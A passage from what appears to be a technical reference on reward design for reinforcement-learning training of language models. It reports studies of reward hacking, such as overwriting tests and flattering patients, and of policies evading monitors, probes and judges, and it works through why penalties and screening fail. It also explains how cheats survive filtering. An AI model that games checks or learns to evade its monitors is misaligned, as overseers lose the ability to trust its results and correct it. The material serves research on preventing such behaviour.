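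The new rule smooths the old one but also changes which drivers count as risky. The old rule admitted a driver who was either close to another road user or about to collide. The new one multiplies two factors, so a large value of either c or t removes most of the computed risk. The paper says that a distant but fast-approaching vehicle keeps a high weight, but under its formula a vehicle 10 metres away and one second from a collision keeps only 0.5%. Using the larger of the two factors instead would keep 72%.

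Lu and colleagues also describe reward hacking on the speed control. The speed score penalises movement, so a stationary car gets the best possible score. The table compares the final model with two that used hard gates. A car counts as stalled if it moves less than 0.1 metres in a time step.

| Model | Speed-steering measure | Cars stalled | Speed relative to recorded traffic | Safety-steering measure |
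|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate, 40,000 training steps | +51.3 | 75.9% | 61% | +2.18 |
| Hard gate, 200,000 steps | +9.5 | 65.4% | 94% | +0.21 |
| Gradual gate, 200,000 steps | +8.15 | 65.1% | 94.7% | +0.66 |

The early model has by far the highest speed score because it stops cars that should be moving. Most of the stalled cars in the final model were presumably parked or waiting, since asking for lower speed raised the share of stalled cars by only 2.1 percentage points. Asking for lower speed at five times the steering strength raised it by 4.6 points.

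The hard gates don't explain the stalling, because the later hard-gated model hardly stalled more than the final one. They don't always produce a weak safety response either, since the early model's was +2.18, though a model that tends to stop its cars may improve its safety score by doing so. In the final model, asking for more safety raised the share of stalled cars by only 0.9 percentage points, and the cars kept 97.9% of the recorded speed.

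### DAPO's sloping length penalty

A limit on answer length can also be gradual. The milder option in *DAPO* imposes no penalty up to 16,384 tokens and stops generation at 20,480. For an answer of L tokens between those points, it adds (16,384 − L)/4,096 to the correctness reward, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Length in tokens | Length penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong or unfinished |
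|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| 19,456 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With a hard cut-off at 16,384 tokens, the reward for a correct answer that was one token too long would fall from +1 to −1, whereas the gradual penalty lowers it by 0.0002. Within the sloping part, another 1,024 tokens of reasoning lower the reward by 0.25, so they raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a correct answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. A very long correct answer still scores higher than a short wrong one.

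An attempt that runs to the end without answering scores −2, lower than any wrong answer that finishes earlier, so running out of room no longer avoids a penalty. Masking truncated attempts as well would undo this, because a wrong answer of 20,000 tokens would score −1.88, while an attempt that continued to 20,480 would have no direct effect on the update.

Masking raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%, and the sloping penalty, added later, raised it from 38% to 41%. Like the gain from dynamic sampling, each of these gains depends on the changes already in place, so the results don't show which of the two methods would work better alone.

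GRPO can make a gradual penalty act like a hard cut-off, just as it can magnify a small bonus when every attempt succeeds. If all four answers in a group are correct and one runs 41 tokens into the penalty zone, that answer loses only 0.01 in reward but gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as it would with the full penalty. DAPO avoids this because its dynamic sampling discards groups in which every answer is correct, but a trainer who adopts the penalty without that filter would still have the problem.

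### When partial credit rewards the wrong programs

In programming, the usual gradual alternative to pass/fail is to reward the fraction of tests passed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models for 768 updates of 64 problems each, with 16 attempts per problem, and changed only the reward. For one model they also replaced GRPO with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

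| Model and method | One attempt: pass/fail | One attempt: fraction | 16 attempts: pass/fail | 16 attempts: fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With a single attempt, the pass/fail and fractional rewards perform about equally, except on Qwen3-4B, where pass/fail is ahead. With 16 attempts, pass/fail is ahead by about two points in all four comparisons. The fractional reward sped up early learning under GRPO, but much less under RLOO. This difference may arise because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one program in a group of 16 passes a tenth of the tests and the rest pass none, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, the same as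 a lone correct solution would get. RLOO gives it 0.1.

The fractional reward provided more signal. Among groups with any variation in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different values. To test whether this signal moved the model toward correct solutions, Li and colleagues took 392 tasks where every attempt had failed at least one test, made one small update on each group, and checked whether a known correct solution became more likely. On average, its probability hardly changed. When they added a correct program to the group, the same kind of update clearly raised its probability.

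One example problem asks for the product, for each number in a matrix, of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that multiplies everything into one huge integer and then divides passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another program takes a more promising approach but passes fewer tests because of a logical error. A reward based on the fraction of tests passed reinforces the brute-force program and discourages the other, even though the other only needs its error fixed.

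To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed programs into those that needed only a small fix and those with an unhelpful approach, such as brute force or fitting the particular tests. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 tasks, and in 36.5% of those 318, the highest-scoring unhelpful program passed more tests than the best fixable one. In 57.4% of all tasks, at least one unhelpful program had a positive advantage while at least one fixable program had a negative one. A task counts towards this second figure even if only one such pair appears among its 16 attempts, so the figure is weak evidence of how strong the conflict is. Both percentages also depend on the language model's classifications.

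Using the fractional reward for the first 256 updates and pass/fail afterwards gave 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, practically the same as using pass/fail throughout. Giving more weight to difficult tests didn't help; it gave 40.4% and 55.3%.

Partial credit is easier to game when it starts before any test passes. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a reward of 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and up to 1 in proportion to the tests passed. A program that prints a single zero therefore gets at least 0.6. A serious attempt that either passes every test or crashes and gets 0.2 has a higher expected reward than the trivial program only if its chance of passing is above 50%. Dividing the three early rewards by ten would lower that threshold to about 4%. But in a group where no program passes any tests, GRPO would cancel the reduction when it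 divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

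## Dropping or penalising attempts that a monitor flags

A policy that overwrites its own tests gets full reward under both pass/fail and partial-credit schemes. When the check itself can be gamed, a trainer can add a monitor and then either drop or penalise the attempts it flags.

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared the two approaches in a benchmark in December 2025, then revised some of their conclusions in a larger paper in November 2026.

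### The December 2025 benchmark

The benchmark is the one with the run_tests() loophole, which Qwen3-4B exploited on 79% of the evaluation problems after training without a monitor. Each run lasted 200 steps and used 992 medium or hard LeetCode problems.

The researchers tried several monitors:

- the true label of every attempt, which makes a perfect monitor
- the same labels with some flipped at random, to simulate accuracies of 90% and 70%
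- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- a judge, here the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the answer

They combined each monitor with screening and with a penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for passing, and ran each combination three times.

With perfect labels, both treatments worked. The penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening let it reach 0.9%, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With imperfect monitors, the penalty was safer, as hacking exceeded 20% in only one penalised run, compared with four screened runs. But screening did less damage to learning. At the same monitor accuracy, the screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). GRPO applies a penalty to a whole answer, so a false alarm discourages everything in a legitimate program,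 while screening only discards the program.

Models trained with more accurate monitors became better programmers, with correlations of 0.83 under screening and 0.75 under penalties. Accuracy did not reliably predict whether a model would hack in a given run, and recall may have mattered more. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Using it to penalise flagged attempts still gave protection, while using it to screen them out failed in two of three runs.

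Three runs are too few to rank the monitors. One of the three runs penalised using the 90% accurate labels broke out, while none did when the 80% accurate probe set the penalty. The probe had also been trained on examples of this loophole, which few trainers would have in advance.

### How large the penalty has to be

The failed run with 90% accurate labels has a simple explanation. A program earns 0.5 for the right format and 3.0 for passing, so a hack that escapes the monitor earns 3.5. One that the monitor catches loses 3.0 and keeps 0.5. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average is

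0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that fails earns 0.5, so hacking is the better option on a problem the policy can't solve. With a penalty of P, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9P on average, which is below 0.5 only if P is greater than 3/0.9 ≈ 3.33. A penalty of 4.0 lowers the average to −0.1.

The same thing happens inside a GRPO group. Suppose 16 attempts at a problem consist of six honest failures and ten hacks, and the monitor flags nine of the hacks. With a penalty of 3.0, the missed hack gets an advantage of +3.87 and every other attempt gets −0.26. The advantages of the ten hacks sum to +1.55 and those of the six honest failures to −1.55, so the update favours hacking. With a penalty of 4.0, the sums are −2.27 for the hacks and +2.27 for the honest failures.

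In the later paper, Wong and colleagues compare the 0.8 with about 1.25, the average reward for trying to solve the problem. When hacking broke out, the policy was solving about 35% of problems. If the monitor also penalises 10% of honest attempts by mistake, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.10 × 3 = 1.25, which is more than hacking earns.

GRPO compares only attempts at the same problem, so whether it favours hacking depends on p, the chance of solving that problem honestly. Under this monitor, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 + 3p, which equals 0.8 when p is 20%. Hacking has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only on problems harder than that. The average solve rate at the start of training was also 20%, so a penalty of 3.0 still favoured hacking on many problems.

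For a monitor with recall r and false positive rate f, an honest try has the higher average reward if

P > 3(1 − p) / (r − f)

Neither study gives this formula, but it follows from their rewards if every hack works. The table applies it to the two monitors in the later study, a judge and a probe. The judge was the language model Qwen3 235B, given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. The probe had learned from examples of deception in unrelated datasets. The rates for both monitors come from tests before training.

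| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Penalty needed if p = 0 | If p = 20% | If p = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Random errors, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | none is enough | none is enough | none is enough |

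The study again used a penalty of 3.0, which in every column is too small to cancel the expected gain from hacking when the monitor is the judge or the probe. Most runs with either monitor did go on to hack. Hacking would have increased the policy's expected reward even if the policy had not learned to evade these monitors, which it also did.

### How hacking survived perfect screening

In the later study, which used ten runs of up to 400 steps per setting, hacking broke out in four of the ten runs with perfect screening, even though the screen had removed every hack from the updates. The 0.9% under perfect screening in the benchmark had looked like a minor problem.

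The cause was the narrow definition of a hack. A correct program that also overwrote the tests didn't count as one, so it stayed in the update with full reward. Programs that wrote replacement tests and then failed them also stayed in.

A group might contain an honest correct program, a correct program that also overwrites the tests, a hack that overwrites the tests, and an honest failure. Screening removes the hack and computes the advantages from the other three attempts, which gives each correct program +0.71 and the failure −1.41. Overwriting the tests therefore receives an advantage of +0.71, with no negative advantage to offset it. A penalty of 3.0 instead keeps the hack in the group and gives it the same reward as the failure. The two correct programs then get +1 each, and the hack and the failure get −1 each, so the advantages of the two programs that overwrite the tests cancel out.

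The habit of overwriting the tests can therefore spread through correct answers despite screening, much as an unwanted trait can survive a perfect filter when a model learns by imitation. Once the model routinely overwrites the tests, it also does so on problems it can't solve, where overwriting them is a hack. In Wong and colleagues' example run, attempts to overwrite the tests eventually made up most of what the screen let through.

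A trainer who knows the loophole could label the act of overwriting, however good the rest of the program is. For a monitor that has no information about the loophole, Wong and colleagues lower the threshold so that it also flags many of the attempted hacks, but this causes more false alarms.

### When honest passes become scarce

Under screening, false alarms increase the share of hacks among the attempts that earn the full reward, an effect that the monitor's average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose a batch of 256 attempts contains 50 honest passes and 50 hacks, and the monitor catches 45 of the hacks. If it wrongly drops 5% of the honest passes, the five remaining hacks make up about 10% of the attempts that earn the full reward. If it wrongly drops 60%, they make up 20%. If its recall then also falls from 90% to 70%, the share rises to 43%.

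When a monitor drops too many attempts (over-screening), the batch shrinks and each hack that gets through has more weight in what is left. The optimiser doesn't necessarily take a smaller step to compensate, since AdamW, which Wong and colleagues use, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. In one screened run of the December benchmark, the probe's accuracy fell until it was dropping more than half of all attempts, and hacks became the great majority of what the model trained on. The same happened in a run with the judge. A few misses are enough to cause this, so it can happen even while the monitor remains fairly accurate.

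Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, studied a shortage of honest reward without any monitor. Their April 2026 study adapts the same coding environment to two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both went through three phases:

1. For about ten steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked something and the model's own program failed them.
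2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that no program could fail, and hacking took over.

The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. Someone who watches only the early part of a run could wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away, because the rate of attempted hacks falls in the second phase.

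To find out what drives the return to hacking, Wu and Tang capped the number of correct attempts that could contribute to each update. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made both models return to hacking sooner. Such a cap has roughly the same effect as false positives under screening, since it discards honest successes but not hacks. Wu and Tang also replaced the hard problems with easy ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking.

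Wong and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B. They made three training sets of equal size, on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems, and used the same test problems for all three. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Models trained on the easiest set were also about 4 points better at solving the test problems. Training for 800 steps instead of 400 barely changed the results on the easiest set, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

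On easier problems, an unmonitored hack still earns 3.5, more than the average honest attempt. But training reinforces the first few hacks less, and that is when the behaviour has to become established. A hack that is the only pass among 16 attempts gets +3.87, but it gets only +1 if seven honest attempts also pass. With a monitor, easier problems also reduce the penalty that the formula requires. For the 90% accurate monitor, the required penalty falls from 3.0 at a solve rate of 20% to 1.9 at 49%.

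The trainer still has to avoid problems that the model always solves, so a reasonable compromise is a mixture with many problems that the model solves about half the time.

### Random errors and errors that a policy can learn

The random monitor with 70% accuracy matched or beat both the judge and the probe in suppressing hacking and in the quality of the final model. According to the table of penalties, the judge should have been a better deterrent than the random monitor, and the probe about as good. But the table assumes that recall stays the same as before training, which is true only when a monitor's errors are random.

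Suppose that hacks come in two styles, and that the monitor catches 95% of the first and 15% of the second. At first, nine hacks out of ten are in the first style, so the monitor's recall is 87%. If a hack earns a reward of 3.5 and the penalty for being caught is 3.0, the first style earns 3.5 − 0.95 × 3 = 0.65 on average and the second earns 3.05. Training therefore shifts the policy towards the second style, and the monitor's recall falls towards 15%. If the monitor instead missed 13% of hacks at random, both styles would earn the same on average, and training would not favour either.

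Wong and colleagues call this monitor evasion. Under the Qwen3 235B judge, features associated with missed hacks became more common during training. On the first three runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. They then gave the same answers to three other judges not used in training, and their accuracy dropped by 30% to 34%. The judges evidently share weaknesses, so a second judge from a different company isn't necessarily an independent check.

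Using a more capable model, GLM 5.1, as the judge helped. It was no more accurate than Qwen3 235B before training, at about 85%, but it lost less accuracy as training went on. The policy trained against it solved 19.4% of test problems at the end, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering improved results for Qwen3 235B but worsened them for GLM 5.1.

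A policy can evade a probe in two ways. In semantic evasion, it writes the kinds of hacks that the probe missed from the start. In representation evasion, its activations change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues separate the two by feeding the same answer to the trained model and the original model. The difference between the probe's two scores, which they call representation drift, can't come from the text.

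In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and drift followed once hacking was common. The drift averaged −0.24 on the probe's scale of 0 to 1 and was concentrated around the layer that the probe read. Both occurred even though the policy received only the penalty and had no access to the probe's workings.

A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment did much better. When Wong and colleagues repeated those three runs with the probe in place, there was no outbreak of hacking and no drift. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in data order, the probe again suppressed hacking, but the average drift was −0.32, meaning that the models had learned to lower the probe's score.

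That can weaken a monitor even in a run that looks clean. In one run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of attempts at the start, and none of them was a hack. Wong and colleagues found that these false alarms had nearly disappeared by step 400, but the probe's recall on stored examples of hacking had also fallen, from 89% to 48%. If hacking had started later, the probe would have missed about half of it.

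### How hard to push

A trainer can increase a monitor's influence by raising the penalty, lowering the threshold for a flag, or making the penalty grow with the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues measure the combined effect as monitor reward dominance, which is the average size of the penalty divided by the average size of the other rewards over the first 20 steps. If 20% of programs pass, the other rewards average about 1.1. A monitor that flags 4% of attempts at a penalty of 3.0 has a dominance of about 0.1. One that flags 40% at the same penalty has a dominance of about 1.1, so it influences the reward about as much as the tests do.

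Greater dominance went with less hacking, with a correlation of −0.65 between dominance and the share of runs that hacked. Small or rare penalties had no effect, and in those runs the policy kept hacking despite the occasional penalty. But greater dominance also went with more drift, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.24. Early in training there are few hacks to catch, so nearly all flags are false alarms, and they reward the policy for lowering its monitor score whether or not it hacks. A policy that earns its reward mostly this way learns evasion better than anything else.

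Earlier work raised the worry that penalties teach concealment. Wong and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising suspicious reasoning can fail to stop the behaviour and lead the model to obscure its reasoning.

A large penalty can make a run degenerate. This happened in 40% of runs where the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing. Suppose that four programs all fail and the probe scores them 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05. With a maximum penalty of 6.0, their rewards are −2.5, −1.9, −1.3 and +0.2, and GRPO gives the last one an advantage of +1.57 only because its probe score is low. In the degenerate runs, failing programs with low probe scores became more common until no program passed and none was penalised. Every program in a group then earned the same reward, and learning stopped. Degeneration was rare overall,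 occurring in 12 of 670 runs, and two of those cases involved partial credit for tests, not a monitor.

Screening exerts much less of this pressure, because a flagged attempt gets no negative advantage and small differences in score don't matter among the attempts that pass. Screening with a probe produced no drift, but it didn't stop semantic evasion, since a hack that the probe misses still earns full reward. Screening with a judge had no benefit. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, and using a high-recall monitor even if it raises many false alarms. Those false alarms make over-screening more likely, so such a monitor is safer on problems that the model often solves.

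### The same choices in two other tasks

Wong and colleagues tested that combination outside programming. In the first task, the model answers patients' questions, and half of the patients suggest a wrong diagnosis. An answer that agrees with a physician's reference scores 1.0. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient scores 0.5, which imitates a judge that favours flattery. The model learns to agree with patients even though a correct answer scores twice as much.

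An ordinary probe penalty did not reduce this. Screening with a lower threshold and easier questions cut the rate of wrong agreement by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the 0.5 reward, while correct answers fell by only 1.2 points. The lower threshold had raised the probe's recall from 18% to 75% and its false positive rate from 10% to 48%, so the screen discarded almost half of the answers it should have kept. That would risk over-screening on hard problems, but here the model began by answering 56% of the easier questions correctly. Penalising answers flagged by a better judge with a lower threshold worked equally well.

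The second task is to write a short biography. The reward adds up scores for detail (the number of factual claims), truth (the share of those claims that are true) and writing quality, and the loophole counts the detail score twice. A model trained without the loophole scored 0.37 for detail, 0.49 for truth and 0.54 for quality. A model trained with it made up facts and scored 0.96, 0.11 and 0.39. The extra detail adds 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 to the reward and the losses in truth and quality subtract 0.53, so making up facts raises the reward by 0.65.

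The improved judge reduced the rate of such biographies by 86.2 points, while the ordinary one had no effect. The truth score still reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 for the model trained without the loophole. The improved probe reduced the rate by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of fabrications in tests before training, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared during training. Both screening and easier subjects made its results slightly worse. Recommendations that worked in two out of three tasks are useful starting points, but they all come from one small model.

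In both tasks, the researchers used labelled examples from the task itself to choose the monitor's threshold. A trainer who faces an unknown form of cheating has no such examples. For that case, the researchers suggest setting the threshold based on how often the monitor flags attempts in the first 15 to 20 steps, before much hacking has begun.

### Scaling the reward by suspicion

A flag can also work gradually, by multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it. Wu and Tang's remedy for the rebound, which they call Advantage Modification, comes in both forms. They look for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts, using pairs of sentences that have nothing to do with programming. Each attempt's score along this direction becomes z, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations. Attempts at or below the average keep their reward r.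 For the others, the new reward is

r − αz in the additive form, and r × (1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))) in the multiplicative form

where α sets the strength. The paper says it reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. All attempts in a group share the same prompt, so that reading couldn't tell them apart, and the score presumably comes from the end of the answer.

The next table works out the reward of a hack and of an honest failure when both have z = 1.

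| Attempt | Original reward | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.13 | −0.23 |

An honest failure with a score below the average keeps its 0.5. The hack still earns more than that under the additive form and under the multiplicative form with α = 1. It becomes the worst choice only when α = 2.

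The results fit this. Without any intervention, Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 99.9%. The multiplicative form reduced it to 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, while the additive form reduced it to 64.8% at α = 2. Llama's hack rate was 78.9% with no intervention, 47.8% with the additive form and 15.1% with the multiplicative form. With the intervention, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems, compared with 1.2% without it and 15.2% when it had trained without access to the tests.

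Hacking may have persisted because z is relative to the group. If all 16 attempts are hacks, those with below-average scores keep the full 3.5. The method is therefore better at preventing hacking from spreading than at reducing it afterwards. An absolute threshold would not have this weakness.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use an absolute score. Their method, published in February 2026, is for training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. It has two stages. First, one language model (the Hacker) searches for answers that the reward model overrates, while a classifier (the Auditor) learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also earns more for answers that the Auditor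 accepts, so each improves against the other. Then the trainers freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on

reward × A^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the severity.

An answer with A = 0.5 keeps half of its reward when γ = 1, a quarter when γ = 2, and an eighth when γ = 3. Beigi and colleagues got the best results with γ = 2 for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and for needlessly long answers, and with γ = 3 for cheating on programming tests. Above those values, hacking continued to fall, but the gate reduced the reward for genuine answers too much.

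The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The fourth column is a control in which the trainers retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers without using the Auditor.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers, % | 34.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
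| Answer length in summaries, tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests, % | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Programming problems solved, % | 31.6 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

The Auditor removed nearly all of the added sycophancy with hardly any loss of helpfulness. Test gaming fell by two thirds but remained almost five times as common as before training.

Among high-reward answers, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward after gating, while exploits kept 5% to 7%. A few exploits that the Auditor missed completely probably account for most of the reward that exploits kept. In the programming task, the Auditor missed 5.2% of exploits, and if those kept nearly all of their reward, they would account for most of the 7.3% average. Raising γ barely reduces their reward, because a score close to 1 stays close to 1 when cubed.

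The formula also works only if rewards are positive. If a reward model scores a bad answer −2, multiplying by 0.1 raises the score to −0.2, so the answer is rewarded for looking suspicious. A trainer whose reward model can produce negative scores has to shift them above zero first.

Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen Auditor is safe because it has already faced a Hacker that tried to evade it. The design rules out one of the failures that Wong and colleagues found, in which the policy evades the monitor by changing its own activations. The Auditor reads the activations of the frozen reward model, so the policy has to change the text to evade it. Semantic evasion remains possible, and a policy that trains for longer than the Hacker did could find text that the Hacker never tried.

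The error rates may also overstate the Auditor's accuracy. Beigi and colleagues report that in programming it wrongly flags 5.6% of genuine answers and misses 5.2% of exploits. Elsewhere they report an AUC of 0.84 for programming, meaning that the Auditor ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine answer 84% of the time. A classifier with those error rates would have an AUC of at least 0.89, so the error rates and the AUC must come from different tests. The AUC of 0.84 suggests that some exploits are much harder to recognise.

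An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit gave some protection against others. The Auditor trained on sycophancy had about as high an AUC for overlong answers as one trained on overlong answers. It transferred less well to programming, where it reduced test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on programming exploits reduced it to 19.6%.

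## Imitating only the outputs that pass a check

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the trainer checks outputs before training, and the model learns to imitate only those that pass, often over several rounds. Lambert calls this one of the most widely used and least documented methods of training on human preferences. In preference training, the check is a reward model, and the trainer keeps only the highest-scoring answers. For mathematics and programming, the check is usually whether the answer is right or the tests pass.

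### STaR and the policy gradient

An early version for reasoning comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. Their loop has four steps:

1. Show a model a few worked examples and have it write out its reasoning and an answer for every problem.
2. Keep the reasoning only where the answer matches the stored one.
3. Fine-tune the original model on what is left.
4. Repeat, using the newly trained model to write the reasoning.

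GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reached 89.5% accuracy on adding numbers of up to five digits after 16 rounds of STaR. A model trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning reached 76.3%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, STaR scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that the filter amounts to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The expected update on a problem x is

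E[ 1(y is correct) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

This method is the basic update rule with A = 1 for a pass and A = 0 for a failure. Failed outputs still become less likely, but only because probabilities add up to 1.

The match is exact only for the first step after sampling. Later steps reuse the same outputs even though the model has since changed. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes the drawback that the starting model's outputs fail the check more often than fresh ones from the updated model would. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves the converse, that policy-gradient training on a pass/fail reward is equivalent to alternating between rejection sampling and fitting the model to the surviving outputs.

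The distribution that the model learns to imitate is

q(y | x) = π(y | x) / P(pass | x) if y passes, and 0 otherwise

Filtering divides the probability of every passing output by the same number, so their relative frequencies don't change. It removes what the check can detect and preserves the model's other habits in the same proportions. For example, CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a blind guess passes 20% of the time. If a model could answer half the questions and guessed on the rest, a sixth of the kept examples would be lucky guesses, with reasoning that doesn't support the answer.

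Problems that the model never solves add no training examples, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues give the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They then remove the hint from the training example, as if the model had reasoned without it. Accuracy on arithmetic rose faster with these examples. But the check is a very weak test of them, since the model can copy the answer from its prompt.

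### How cheats carry over from one round to the next

The example and table here are this reference's own calculation. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are correct, 5% are cheats and 94% are plainly wrong. The check accepts every correct output and 10% of the cheats, and rejects everything else. It keeps 1% + 0.5% = 1.5% of all outputs, so a third of the kept data is cheats even though the check rejected 90% of the cheats.

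Suppose also that fine-tuning makes the model reproduce this mixture, with two correct outputs for every cheat. If the check misses cheats at random, it again catches nine in ten. The share of cheats in the kept data falls to 0.033 / (0.667 + 0.033), or about 5%, and then to 0.5% in the next round.

But the tenth of cheats that the check misses may all be of one kind that it never recognises. After the first round, the model's only cheats are of that kind, so they all pass and the share of cheats stays at a third. The trainer now sees a pass rate of 100%, which looks like complete success.

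Even this assumes that honest attempts always pass once the model has trained on correct answers, but many will fail on new problems. If honest attempts pass at rate a and cheats pass at rate m, each further round multiplies the ratio of cheats to correct outputs by m/a. Cheating therefore dies out only if cheats pass less often than honest attempts.

| Which cheats the check misses | Honest attempts that pass in later rounds | Cheats in kept data, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
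|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | All | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |
| A random tenth | Half | 33% | 9% | 2% |
| One kind, always | All | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One kind, always | Half | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Restarting from the original model in each round, as STaR does, doesn't prevent this, because the contaminated model generates the next set of examples. The calculation also treats all tasks as one pool. On a task where only cheats pass, repeating the filter can't improve the mixture, even if the filter's errors are random.

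In the *Countdown-Code* tasks, a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, and it can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these were cheats, although o4-mini had not been prompted to cheat. The filter checked only whether a solution passed the tests, so it could not remove cheats that passed.

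The researchers trained several smaller models on this data and then applied reinforcement learning with the same tests as the reward. The hack rate was almost zero when reinforcement learning began, so testing the fine-tuned models then would have revealed little wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was first trained on this data, its hack rate rose during reinforcement learning to 96.3% in the final evaluation (85.0% when it sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the likeliest one). Nearly all of its hacks disabled the checking function. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack during reinforcement learning without an imitation stage, always changed the target number instead. This suggests that models learned a particular method, as well as a general tendency to hack, from the few cheats in the data.

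Llama-3.1-8B never started hacking, even after training on the same data. With 2,000 examples in every set, smaller models trained on 5% cheats started hacking later than those trained on 10% or 20%, and two of the three also levelled off at a lower hacking rate.

### A filter that removed every cheat

With a perfect check, m = 0, and the calculation predicts no cheats after one round. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tests whether a perfect check is enough to prevent cheating. It uses short programming problems whose prompts include test cases, one of which is wrong. A program can pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, and a language-model judge counts any such program as a hack.

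The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (standing instructions given before the task) telling it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time. They selected honest solutions from ten attempts per problem, filtered these again, and read many of them, removing two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.

They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways. Standard training kept the system prompt that encouraged hacking, while "re-contextualized" training removed it, much as STaR removes its hint. On new problems of the same type, standard training lowered the hack rate, but re-contextualized training raised it significantly above the original model's, even though every training example ended in an honest program.

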